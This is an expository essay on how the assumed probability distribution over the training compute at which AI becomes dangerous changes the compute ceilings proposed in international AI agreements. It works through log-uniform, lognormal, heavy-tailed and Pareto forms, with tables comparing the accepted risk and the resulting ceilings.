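# How the assumed probability distribution affects estimates of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous

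## What danger-onset compute is and what risk a ceiling accepts

The training compute of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and it is one of the few facts about a future model that its developer can know in advance. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want an international agreement that forbids training runs above a fixed amount of compute, so that nobody builds a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Choosing that limit well requires knowing how much compute a dangerous system takes, which nobody knows. A planner can at best use a probability distribution, which gives the probability that the required amount lies below 10^22 operations, below 10^24, and so on. The estimated risk of a given limit therefore depends on which distribution the planner assumes.

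### Training compute and why agreements limit it

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 5,300 of these chips for a week, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the same chips for nearly two years. Training compute is the total number of operations, regardless of speed, so a small cluster that runs for long enough reaches the same figure as a large one.

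Amounts of training compute differ so much that people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude above 10^24. Heim and Koessler report that AI training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010, which is one order of magnitude every 20 months.

There is some dispute about which compute to include in the total. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers refine a model with further training, called post-training. Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out, since in 2024 fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. But they also cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise a model's capability by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Counting only pre-training compute can therefore miss gains equivalent to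 up to 1.3 orders of magnitude more compute.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* why it would limit compute rather than capabilities. Developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it. If the model is dangerous, it already exists by then, and containing it may be impossible. Developers can calculate compute before training from the number of chips, their speed, and the length of the run. Outsiders can also check compute, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can monitor. Heim and Koessler note that the companies renting out computing power could confirm how much a developer used without revealing the developer's methods.

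Compute tracks danger only roughly, since a model with good data and algorithms can outperform one trained with far more FLOP. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as a first filter. In their proposal, crossing a threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention, and tests of the model should then determine which safety measures it needs. Under a ban, there is no second step. If the agreement holds, no new model above the limit exists to test, so how well the ban works depends almost entirely on whether the limit is in the right place.

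### One unknown number

The limit has to stay below *danger-onset compute*, which is the smallest amount of training compute that can produce a system with a specified dangerous capability using the algorithms available on a specified date.

The definition needs the capability because different dangers may begin at very different scales. MIRI mentions artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), an automated AI researcher, and help for novices who want to make biological weapons. Each of these has its own danger-onset compute, and a limit low enough to rule out superintelligence may still leave room for a weapons tutor. The definition needs the date because better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. (Most published estimates in this area concern neither superintelligence nor weapons. They concern "transformative AI", roughly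 AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and carrying them over to danger takes a further assumption.)

For a given capability and date, danger-onset compute is a single number, though people have different beliefs about what it is. When a forecaster gives a 5% probability that it lies below 10^24 FLOP, she means there is a 5% chance that the algorithms of that date can produce the dangerous system with 10^24 FLOP. She does not mean that 5% of training runs of that size would turn out dangerous.

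Because danger-onset compute is a single unknown number, forecasters can't check their estimates against repeated cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Two careful people can therefore hold quite different distributions for years without evidence contradicting either of them. It also means that a hundred training runs just below a limit share one 5% risk rather than carrying a hundred independent ones. If the danger-onset level is below the limit, any of those runs might produce the dangerous system; otherwise, all of them are safe in this sense.

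### From a distribution to a ceiling

Write X for the base-10 logarithm of danger-onset compute, so that X = 24 means 10^24 FLOP. Write F for the cumulative distribution of X:

F(x) = P(X ≤ x).

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to a *ceiling* of 10^x FLOP. A dangerous system can be trained under the agreement exactly when danger-onset compute is at or below the ceiling, that is, when X ≤ x. The probability of this is the *accepted risk*, F(x). Since F never falls as x grows, raising the ceiling never lowers the accepted risk.

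The accepted risk, F(x), is the probability that a dangerous system could be trained without exceeding the ceiling. For a catastrophe to follow, someone would have to build such a system, with enough skill to use only the minimum compute needed, and the system would have to do harm. The probability of a catastrophe from permitted training is therefore lower than F(x), perhaps much lower. F(x) does not cover catastrophes from secret runs above the ceiling.

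A negotiator would more likely start from the other end, with a *tolerance* ε, the largest accepted risk she will allow. The highest ceiling she can agree to is then the largest x for which F(x) ≤ ε. If F rises smoothly, with no jumps or flat stretches, that is

x = F⁻¹(ε),

the ε quantile of the distribution. With a tolerance of 1%, the ceiling sits at the 1% quantile, the compute level with 1% of the probability below it.

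Suppose a hypothetical forecaster puts 1% of her probability below 10^22.5 FLOP, 5% below 10^24, 10% below 10^25 and half below 10^29. At a tolerance of 1%, her ceiling is 10^22.5, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. At 5%, it is 10^24. Raising her median, which people would probably quote as her best guess, from 10^29 to 10^32 would not change either ceiling as long as the low end of her distribution stayed the same.

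### How MIRI and others chose their limits

The most detailed proposal for a ceiling is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Post-training above 10^23 FLOP would also be illegal, including on models that predate the agreement.

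These numbers are low. MIRI estimates that a run at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier when it was released, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP.

MIRI does not derive the ceiling from a probability distribution. It says "nobody knows" how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or an AI with any other notable dangerous capability. It also explains that scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its performance, are not much help in forecasting this. They predict a statistical error score, which someone would have to translate into real-world abilities. They also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both have been improving quickly.

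MIRI supports its ceiling with an argument for caution rather than a derivation. In its analogy, a driver heading through fog towards a cliff, with almost no idea how far off it is, should "slam on the brakes". Two other considerations also favour a low ceiling. When MIRI wrote, AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI also expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, during which time 10^24 FLOP would come to produce a more capable model. A higher ceiling would be easier to monitor, since inspectors will notice 100,000 chips more readily than 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. The monitoring limit of 10^22 was also set high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not break the rules by accident.

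The analogy of driving toward a cliff in fog is a good argument for a low ceiling but a weak one for any particular ceiling. A driver who slams on the brakes comes to a stop, whereas MIRI's agreement would let new training continue up to 10^24 FLOP. Justifying that limit over 10^23 or 10^25 requires at least a rough probability distribution over the compute at which AI becomes dangerous, and some idea of the value of further training before that point. MIRI calls its figures a current best guess and says it is not tied to them.

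MIRI writes that adopting the ceiling would be "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for a superintelligence with the algorithms and data of the time before the agreement. It describes another gamble at the monitoring limit, that 10^22 FLOP will not be enough even with whatever algorithms people develop illegally afterwards. These are bets on two different unknowns because the algorithms differ. In the notation above, the first is a bet that F(24) is acceptably small. The second is a bet that G(22) is, where G is the distribution for the better, illicit algorithms and is therefore shifted towards lower compute. MIRI does not estimate the probability of losing either bet.

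People disagree about how much risk a given ceiling carries. On the forum LessWrong, where MIRI also posted its reasoning, one commenter thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. A single modern AI chip can perform that much computation in 27 hours, and the commenter concluded that no plan should depend on enforcing a limit that low. Anyone who gives that figure real weight cannot consider 10^24 FLOP a cautious ceiling.

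MIRI concedes that a limit set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", since the limit is meant to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues likewise list forgone beneficial capabilities among the drawbacks of their agreement, along with costs for industry and financial markets. Under the draft, people could keep using models from before the agreement, including those above the ceiling, and there could be exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which would reduce the loss. The world would mostly give up models that nobody has trained yet, and their value is about as hard to estimate as their danger.

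Two years earlier, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21. The treaty text gives no derivation for these numbers and describes them as "imperfect proxies". It provides for a review at least once a year because dangerous systems are expected to need less and less compute. The same ceiling therefore accepts somewhat more risk in 2025 than it did in 2023, since algorithms improved in between.

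*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed several other proposals, in which regulation would begin at levels ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One of them would set its unconditional ban at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.4 orders of magnitude above MIRI's.

### Thresholds already in law

Two compute thresholds in force today are higher still, but neither is a ban or an official estimate of where danger begins.

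In the European Union the figure is 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, version consolidated to July 2026). *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that providers may contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do. Providers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine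 providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP remains legal.

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and other later training (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as structured transparency "without freezing a technology".

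A legislator's choice of 10^25 or 10^26 is poor evidence about F. Those thresholds impose duties rather than a ban. If California's number is too low, some developers file reports about harmless models that still get built, whereas a ceiling that is too low prevents harmless models from being built. The Commission is also to amend its figure to reflect the state of the art, and California's Department of Technology must recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition so that it applies to models at the frontier. Both numbers may well rise as the leading models grow, while danger-onset compute falls as algorithms improve.

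### Why the shape of F matters

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is reasonable if F(24) is within one's risk tolerance, but judging that requires knowing F far into its lower tail, which is difficult. People who think about AI forecasting may have a view on the middle of the distribution, but few have a considered view on its 1% quantile. In practice, a forecaster picks a convenient formula, fits it to the part of the distribution she has opinions about, and uses it to extrapolate the rest.

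The ceiling can be very sensitive to the assumed slope of F near it. A small change in tolerance moves the ceiling by roughly that change divided by the slope. If F rises by two percentage points per order of magnitude in that region, relaxing the tolerance from 1% to 2% raises the ceiling by half an order of magnitude. If F rises by only 0.2 points per order of magnitude, the same relaxation raises the ceiling by five orders of magnitude, which is more than the gap between MIRI's monitoring limit and California's reporting threshold. Both slopes are compatible with the same median, so a recommended ceiling may reflect the assumed shape of F as well as evidence about AI.

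## Log-uniform, lognormal and heavy-tailed distributions over compute

Forecasters can choose from a handful of standard formulas for F. Each describes X, the logarithm of danger-onset compute, so a distance of 3 in X means three orders of magnitude of compute.

### Log-uniform

The log-uniform distribution has equal probability for every order of magnitude between a floor, 10^a, and a top, 10^b, and none outside them:

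F(x) = (x − a)/(b − a) for a ≤ x ≤ b.

F is 0 below the floor and 1 above the top. (The SciPy documentation page *Log-Uniform Distribution* gives the same formula for raw amounts instead of logarithms.) With a floor at 10^24 FLOP and a top at 10^40, each of the 16 orders of magnitude has a probability of 6.25%, so F rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

The usual argument for a log-uniform distribution is ignorance of scale. Owen Cotton-Barratt makes it in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about one-off problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or a machine superintelligence. In his model, a problem is solved completely once the resources put into it reach a threshold, and anything less achieves nothing. Danger-onset compute fits this model well, with FLOP as the resource. He counts people as ignorant of the scale if they would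 put no more than about 30% of their probability in any tenfold range. He argues that their probability curve should be fairly smooth on a logarithmic scale, so a flat line is a tolerable approximation to any short stretch of it. Under that approximation, every doubling of resources brings the same chance of success.

A flat line can't go on forever, though, because the total probability would exceed 1. Someone has to pick the ends, and Cotton-Barratt starts the distribution where the problem could first plausibly be solved. In his example the flat line stays within about a factor of two of the smooth curve, but only over the central range. Knowledge about either end also spoils the flatness. If a task includes a routine part that costs 1,000 units, all the probability lies above 1,000 and may bunch up just past it. If a slow but certain method would cost 100,000, there is a spike of probability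 at 100,000. (For AI, simulating the whole of evolution might be a slow method of this kind.)

Setting F(x) equal to the tolerance ε gives the ceiling:

x = a + ε(b − a).

In the example above, a tolerance of 1% puts the ceiling at 10^24.16, or about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is barely above the floor. Raising the floor by one order of magnitude raises the ceiling by 0.99 of an order of magnitude, while raising the top by the same amount raises it by only 0.01. Not knowing the scale is a reason to assume a flat distribution between the endpoints, but it is not a reason to choose any particular floor, which almost entirely determines the ceiling. A floor at 10^24 also assigns zero probability to 10^23 FLOP being enough, and that certainty is hard to reconcile with not knowing the scale.

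### The dispute over spreading probability evenly

AI forecasters have argued about whether to spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude of compute or concentrate it around a best guess. One argument for the even spread starts with an upper bound. Suppose that simulating evolution would certainly work and would take 10^41 FLOP, and that the largest training runs so far have used 10^24 FLOP. Spreading the probability evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude in between gives each one nearly 6%.

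Danger-onset compute depends on whichever available method needs the least compute. The even spread is a rough first estimate that covers all methods, including ones the forecaster has not thought of. The 10^41 figure is an estimate for only one method, simulated evolution. A bell curve around 10^41 would suit that method alone, which has almost no chance of working with a trillionth of the compute. The forecaster could list the methods and give each its own bell curve, as some published estimates do, but the more methods she missed, the less reliable the result would be.

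A second objection, which seems harder to answer, is that the probabilities in a log-uniform distribution depend on its upper bound. If the bound turned out to be 40 orders of magnitude above today's training runs instead of 20, the probability on each order of magnitude would fall from 5% to 2.5%. The probability that slightly larger neural networks suffice would then halve, even though nobody had learned anything about neural networks.

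The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had a more precise version of this argument in the comments on Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They were discussing the compute needed for transformative AI and similarly advanced systems, not the compute at which AI becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo had argued that anyone who is 80% confident that 12 more orders of magnitude of compute would suffice should be at least 40% confident that six would. Carlsmith objected that this seemed to require a log-uniform distribution, which is a much stronger assumption than that the curve has no sharp spike near 12. Kokotajlo replied by drawing the least spiky curve he could with 80% of the probability below 12, and it had to drop steeply just beyond that point. He thought nobody could justify that drop, because it requires great confidence in one's ability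 to distinguish two outlandish and very similar scenarios.

Carlsmith then accepted something close to Kokotajlo's claim for a person who starts at 80%. His own probabilities were lower, at 65% for 12 orders of magnitude and 25% for six, and Kokotajlo agreed that a lower total leaves room for a peak. This largely resolved their dispute, at least about the middle of the curve. Carlsmith's 25% averages about 4% for each of the first six orders of magnitude, but a 1% ceiling depends on how the 25% is distributed among them, which neither of them needed to settle.

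### Lognormal

A forecaster who prefers a peak will probably use the lognormal:

F(x) = Φ((x − m)/s).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, m is the median of X, and s is its standard deviation in orders of magnitude. About two thirds of the probability lies within s of the median.

Forecasters often state their views in just this form, as a centre and a spread. In a discussion of *A compute based framework*, a forum post about forecasting AI, its author put the training compute for transformative AI at around 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. That statement does not specify a distribution family. If it describes a lognormal, the probability is 16% below 10^29, 2.3% below 10^26, 0.13% below 10^23 and 0.003% below 10^20. The successive steps of three orders of magnitude divide the probability by 7, then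 17, then 43. At a distance d far below the median,

F(m − d) ≈ (s / (d√(2π))) · exp(−d²/(2s²)),

so F never reaches zero, but it falls faster and faster.

The argument for the lognormal assumes that required compute is the product of many uncertain factors, none of which dominates or depends strongly on the others. The logarithm of such a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, which is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. The log-uniform has no comparable argument based on how compute requirements arise.

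The best-known estimate of this sort, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, does badly on all three conditions. Several of its components involve only about five steps. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* explains that they start from the computation a human brain performs, adjust for the inefficiency of current algorithms, and use the result to derive the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network), then the number of data points needed to train them, and finally the computation each data point takes.

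The steps also depend on one another, since the number of data points is derived from the number of parameters, which is derived from an estimate of the brain's computation. If data needs grow in proportion to parameters, an estimate of brain computation that is ten times too high makes the estimate of training compute a hundred times too high. One step may also contribute most of the uncertainty. Three of the estimate's six components differ only in the amount of computation assumed for each meaningful data point. If one step does contribute most of the uncertainty, the distribution of the product has roughly the same shape as the distribution for that step, which need not be a bell curve.

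Even when its conditions hold, the central limit theorem guarantees only that the difference between the true F and the approximation shrinks as the number of factors grows. A difference of 0.1 percentage points is trivial at the median, but at the 0.1% quantile it is as large as the probability being estimated. For example, the product of six independent factors, each log-uniform over three orders of magnitude, has a standard deviation of about 2.1 orders of magnitude. The exact probability that the product falls at least three orders of magnitude below its median is 8.1%, and a lognormal with the same median and spread gives 7.9%. For 7.5 orders of magnitude, the exact probability is 0.002% and the lognormal gives 0.02%, which is about nine times too high.

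In that example the lognormal overstates the risk at low compute, because the factors have hard limits and the lognormal has none. It can just as easily understate that risk. The lognormal with a median of 10^32 and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude puts 0.13% of its probability below 10^23. Adding a 2% chance that the estimate of one factor is six orders of magnitude too high raises this to 0.45%. The same change raises the probability below 10^32 only from 50% to 51%, a difference too small for a forecaster to notice in her own beliefs. The argument from many factors therefore reasonably supports using a lognormal for the middle of F, but it gives little reason to trust the lognormal's 1% quantile.

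### Log-logistic

*What's a good probability distribution family*, a question on the forum LessWrong, is about predicting when artificial general intelligence will arrive. One commenter called the lognormal a good first guess but thought its tails were "too small (at both ends)". The commenter gave no reason and was discussing dates, but the same objection could apply to compute.

The commenter's suggested replacements differ considerably in their lower tails. An Erlang distribution, which describes the waiting time until several random events have happened, has a heavier lower tail than a lognormal and a lighter upper tail. A Fréchet distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws, has a lighter lower tail and a heavier upper tail. Of the suggested distributions, only the log-logistic and its generalisation, the Singh–Maddala, are heavier than a lognormal in both tails.

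The log-logistic has the formula

F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − m)/k)),

where m is again the median and k sets the spread. The standard deviation is πk/√3, or about 1.8k. The formula is easiest to understand in terms of odds, the probability that a given amount of compute suffices divided by the probability that it does not. Under a log-logistic, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies these odds by the same number, e^(1/k). With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, k is 1.65 and the multiplier is 1.83.

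Far below the median, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so F also falls by a constant factor of about 1.83 for each order of magnitude. This makes F proportional to roughly the 0.26th power of the FLOP count. Under a lognormal with the same standard deviation, F falls by a factor of 2.3 between six and seven orders of magnitude below the median, and by a factor of 4.3 between 12 and 13.

The main reason to use a log-logistic distribution is that its constant odds multiplier is simple to explain and calculate with. Nothing known about AI implies that the multiplier should be constant.

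### Student-t and Cauchy tails from uncertainty about the spread

A better argument for heavy tails starts from the lognormal itself. A forecaster who uses a lognormal has to choose a value for s, and she is unlikely to be sure of it.

*Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) models uncertainty about the standard deviation of a bell curve as a tree. The estimated standard deviation has some rate of error, so the true value may be higher or lower by that proportion, with equal probability. The rate of error is also an estimate with its own error, which adds another layer of branches.

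Suppose the median is 10^32 FLOP, the standard deviation is three orders of magnitude, and the rate of error is one third, so that the true standard deviation is either two or four orders of magnitude. Averaging the two lognormals lowers the probability below 10^30 slightly, from 25% to 23%, but triples the probability below 10^24, from 0.4% to 1.1%. A second layer with the same rate of error raises the latter to 1.7%. Greater overall variance explains only part of the initial rise to 1.1%, since a single lognormal with the same variance as the average of the two would have just 0.6% below 10^24.

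The forecaster's three orders of magnitude may already include her doubts about the spread. In that case, the extra branches would count those doubts twice, and she would be right to keep the overall width the same. But if her belief is an average over narrower and wider bell curves, it still has more probability in the far tails than one bell curve of that width, as in the last comparison.

*The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (2012) considers an unlimited number of layers of error. If the proportional errors stay constant or grow from one layer to the next, the distribution has infinite variance, even though it began as a bell curve. If they shrink, the variance stays finite but the tails are still fatter than a bell curve's. The paper concludes that a thin-tailed distribution is unwarranted unless the higher-order errors can be completely eliminated. This holds for any estimate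 with an uncertain spread, but the heaviness of the tails over compute depends on the error rates, which the argument gives no way to measure.

Replacing the branches with a continuous range of possible spreads leads to the Student-t distribution. Write d for the distance from the median and λ for 1/s², which is large when the spread is narrow. The derivation takes three steps:

1. For a known λ, the bell curve's density at distance d is proportional to √λ · exp(−λd²/2).
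2. The forecaster expresses her uncertainty about λ with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(ν/2 − 1) · exp(−λντ²/2). Here τ is her central guess at the spread, and ν measures how firmly she holds it.
3. Multiplying the two and integrating over all values of λ gives a density proportional to (1 + d²/(ντ²))^(−(ν+1)/2).

This is the density of a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Because X is a logarithm, the matching distribution over compute is called the log-Student-t, and

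F(x) = T_ν((x − m)/τ),

where T_ν is the cumulative Student-t distribution. The averaging has turned an exponential into a power. Far below the median, F falls in proportion to 1/d^ν, and d is already a logarithm of compute. With ν = 3, going from 20 to 40 orders of magnitude below the median divides the probability by only about eight. As ν grows, the distribution approaches a lognormal.

In ordinary statistics, ν is close to the number of observations behind the estimate of the spread. A weather forecaster with thousands of past errors on record can treat the spread of her errors as known. Nobody has a record of past errors in estimating the compute at which AI becomes dangerous, which is a reason to choose a small ν but doesn't determine how small. The second step uses the gamma distribution largely because it makes the integral easy.

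Setting ν to 1 gives the log-Cauchy:

F(x) = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan((x − m)/γ).

The log-Cauchy replaces τ with γ, and half of its probability lies within γ of the median. At a large distance d below the median, F is about γ/(πd), so doubling the distance only halves the probability. This tail is too heavy to take literally. With a median of 10^32 FLOP and γ = 2, there is a 2% probability that a single floating-point operation is enough to train the dangerous system. A forecaster could cut the distribution off at a level she considers impossible, but that would bring back the hand-chosen floor that made the log-uniform so arbitrary. The log-Cauchy is more useful as an extreme case than as a description of anyone's beliefs.

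Solving each formula for x gives the ceiling at a tolerance of ε. The last column shows how the ceiling changes when the tolerance is tightened from 1% to 0.1%.

| Family | Ceiling (base-10 logarithm of FLOP) | From 1% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | a + ε(b − a) | falls by 0.009(b − a), never below the floor |
| Lognormal | m + s · Φ⁻¹(ε) | falls by 0.76s |
| Log-logistic | m + k · ln(ε/(1 − ε)) | falls by 2.3k |
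| Log-Student-t | m + τ · T_ν⁻¹(ε) | distance below the median grows roughly 10^(1/ν) times |
| Log-Cauchy | m − γ/tan(πε) | distance below the median grows tenfold |

### Why a Pareto distribution has no lower tail

Statisticians usually use "heavy-tailed" to describe the large values of a quantity itself, not of its logarithm. By the most common definition, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls more slowly than any exponential, which includes the lognormal. Here the term means more narrowly that a distribution has more probability than a lognormal far from the median on the logarithmic scale, at both low and high compute. The Pareto, the most famous heavy-tailed distribution, doesn't meet this narrower definition because it has no tail at low compute.

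With a floor at 10^a, the Pareto is

F(x) = 1 − 10^(−α(x − a)) for x ≥ a,

and 0 below the floor. A smaller α means a heavier upper tail.

Cotton-Barratt also gives a respectable argument for the Pareto distribution. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem starts with a power law, which has the same shape at every scale. If people have already spent a certain amount of resources without success, she rules out everything below that amount, which leaves a Pareto distribution with that amount as its minimum. Cotton-Barratt credits Fallenstein and Mennen with proposing this model for general-purpose AI. He also mentions two drawbacks. The model implies a nontrivial chance of success at every moment, even though people may be confident that they are nowhere near a solution, and it implies that the problem is certainly solvable.

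More recently, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applied the Pareto distribution to how long AI progress will continue. The scaling era had lasted about seven years, since 2019, so the distribution's minimum was seven years. With α = 1, the probability that the trend would end within another two years was 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The Pareto has the same weakness as the log-uniform when used to set a ceiling on compute. F is zero up to the floor and rises most steeply just above it. With α = 1, a 1% tolerance puts the ceiling only 1% above the floor.

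Making the upper tail much heavier hardly changes the 1% ceiling. If α falls from 1 to 0.1, the 90% quantile rises from 1 order of magnitude above the floor to 10 orders of magnitude, but the 1% ceiling rises only from 1% above the floor to 11%. The ceiling becomes slightly less strict because the heavier tail takes probability away from the region just above the floor. Rearranging the probability above the ceiling would not change the accepted risk.

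## The same central estimate under five distributions

An imaginary forecaster thinks danger-onset compute is equally likely to lie above or below 10^28 FLOP, with a 10% probability that it lies below 10^26 and a 10% probability that it lies above 10^30. These round numbers are illustrative, not an estimate of where danger begins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the five curves in this example place between 15% and 24% of the probability below that level. A forecaster who considers Grok 4 harmless would want to remove some of that probability. The example ignores such evidence so that only the distribution family varies.

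Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, notes that experts are often comfortable giving only a median and quartiles. These three numbers fix only three points on F. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) points out that infinitely many distributions pass through any finite set of quantiles, so someone has to choose a family of distributions to get a unique answer.

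### Fitting the curves

All five families and the forecaster's numbers are symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so each curve has its median at 28. The distance between the median and the 10% quantile, two orders of magnitude, determines each curve's one remaining parameter.

- Log-uniform: 80% of the probability covers the four orders of magnitude from 26 to 30, which makes 20% for each. The whole range is therefore five orders of magnitude wide, from 10^25.5 to 10^30.5.
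- Lognormal: the standard bell curve has its 10% and 90% quantiles at −1.2816 and 1.2816, so s = (30 − 26)/(1.2816 + 1.2816) = 1.56.
- Log-logistic: the odds that a given amount of compute suffices are 1 to 1 at the median and 1 to 9 at the 10% quantile. Hence exp(2/k) = 9, and k = 2/ln 9 = 0.91. The odds triple with every order of magnitude.
- Log-Student-t with three degrees of freedom: the standard version has its 10% quantile at −1.638, so τ = 2/1.638 = 1.22.
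- Log-Cauchy: F(26) = 10% requires γ = 2 · tan(0.1π) = 0.65.

The choice of three degrees of freedom is a convention. *Getting Started with SHELF* gives three as the default for Student-t curves in SHELF, software that turns expert judgements into distributions.

### Accepted risk at four ceilings

Table 1. Accepted risk at each ceiling, for a median of 10^28 FLOP and 10% and 90% quantiles of 10^26 and 10^30

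| Family | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 0 | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| Lognormal | 0.5% | 2.7% | 10% | 26% |
| Log-logistic | 1.2% | 3.6% | 10% | 25% |
| Log-Student-t (ν = 3) | 2.3% | 4.6% | 10% | 24% |
| Log-Cauchy | 5.1% | 6.8% | 10% | 18% |

Three of the columns match proposed limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the prohibitions in four draft agreements. One begins at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The remaining level, 10^26, is California's reporting threshold and, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a standard for additional scrutiny.

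For this forecaster, a ban above 10^27 would be far too lax under any of the five families, since it would leave a risk of at least 18%. The choice of family matters much more for a ban above 10^24, which would meet a 1% risk tolerance under the log-uniform and the lognormal but not under the log-logistic, the log-Student-t or the log-Cauchy.

Scher and colleagues chose a ceiling of 10^24 for their agreement partly because they expect AIs built with current algorithms to be dangerous only above that level. All five distributions are consistent with that expectation, since their medians are 10,000 times higher than the ceiling. But the accepted risk ranges from nothing to one in 20 depending on the distribution, so a negotiator can't tell from such an expectation how much risk she is taking.

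The order of the families reverses at 10^26, the 10% quantile. The log-uniform gives the lowest risk below that point and the highest at 10^27, while the log-Cauchy does the opposite. Each distribution places 40% of its probability between 10^26 and the median, but a heavy-tailed one puts most of this close to the median, whereas the log-uniform spreads it evenly. A heavier tail is therefore more pessimistic here only for ceilings below the 10% quantile.

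### Ceilings for four tolerances

Reading the curves in the other direction gives the highest ceiling that each tolerance allows.

Table 2. Highest ceiling for each tolerance, as an exponent of ten

| Family | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 26 | 25.75 | 25.55 | 25.505 |
| Lognormal | 26 | 25.4 | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Log-logistic | 26 | 25.3 | 23.8 | 21.7 |
| Log-Student-t (ν = 3) | 26 | 25.1 | 22.5 | 15.5 |
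| Log-Cauchy | 26 | 23.9 | 7.3 | −179 |

At a tolerance of 10%, the choice of distribution makes no difference, because the forecaster supplied that quantile herself. It still makes little difference at 5%, except for the log-Cauchy, as the other four ceilings lie within about 0.6 orders of magnitude of one another. At 1%, those four span 3.1 orders of magnitude, so the ceiling on training compute is more than 1,000 times as high under the log-uniform as under the log-Student-t. At 0.1%, the four ceilings span ten orders of magnitude.

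The reason is that each family has its own exchange rate between probability and distance. Write q for the 10% quantile. For any family that is symmetric on the logarithmic scale,

ceiling = m − r · (m − q),

where r is a multiplier that depends only on the family and the tolerance. At a tolerance of 10%, r is 1 for every family. At 1% it is 1.2 for the log-uniform, 1.8 for the lognormal, 2.1 for the log-logistic, 2.8 for the log-Student-t and 10.3 for the log-Cauchy. In the example m − q is 2, so the lognormal ceiling lies 3.6 orders of magnitude below the median and the log-Student-t ceiling 5.5.

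The formula also works for other forecasts. A more uncertain forecaster might have a median of 10^32 and a 10% quantile of 10^27. Her 1% ceiling would be 10^22.9 under the lognormal and 10^18.1 under the log-Student-t, a gap of 4.8 orders of magnitude instead of 1.9. The gap between distributions grows with the forecaster's uncertainty, and forecasters who know little about danger-onset compute most need a formula to fill in the tail.

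The same thing happens in duller settings. In a worked example from *Getting Started with SHELF*, two experts agree on quartiles for a candidate's share of the vote: 25%, 30% and 40%. The software's normal curve puts the 5% quantile at a vote share of 12.5%, its Student-t curve at 7.5% and its lognormal at 17.3%. The lowest judgement the experts gave was the 25% quantile, so even the 5% quantile is an extrapolation. (The curves do not fit the lopsided quartiles exactly, which accounts for some of the difference.)

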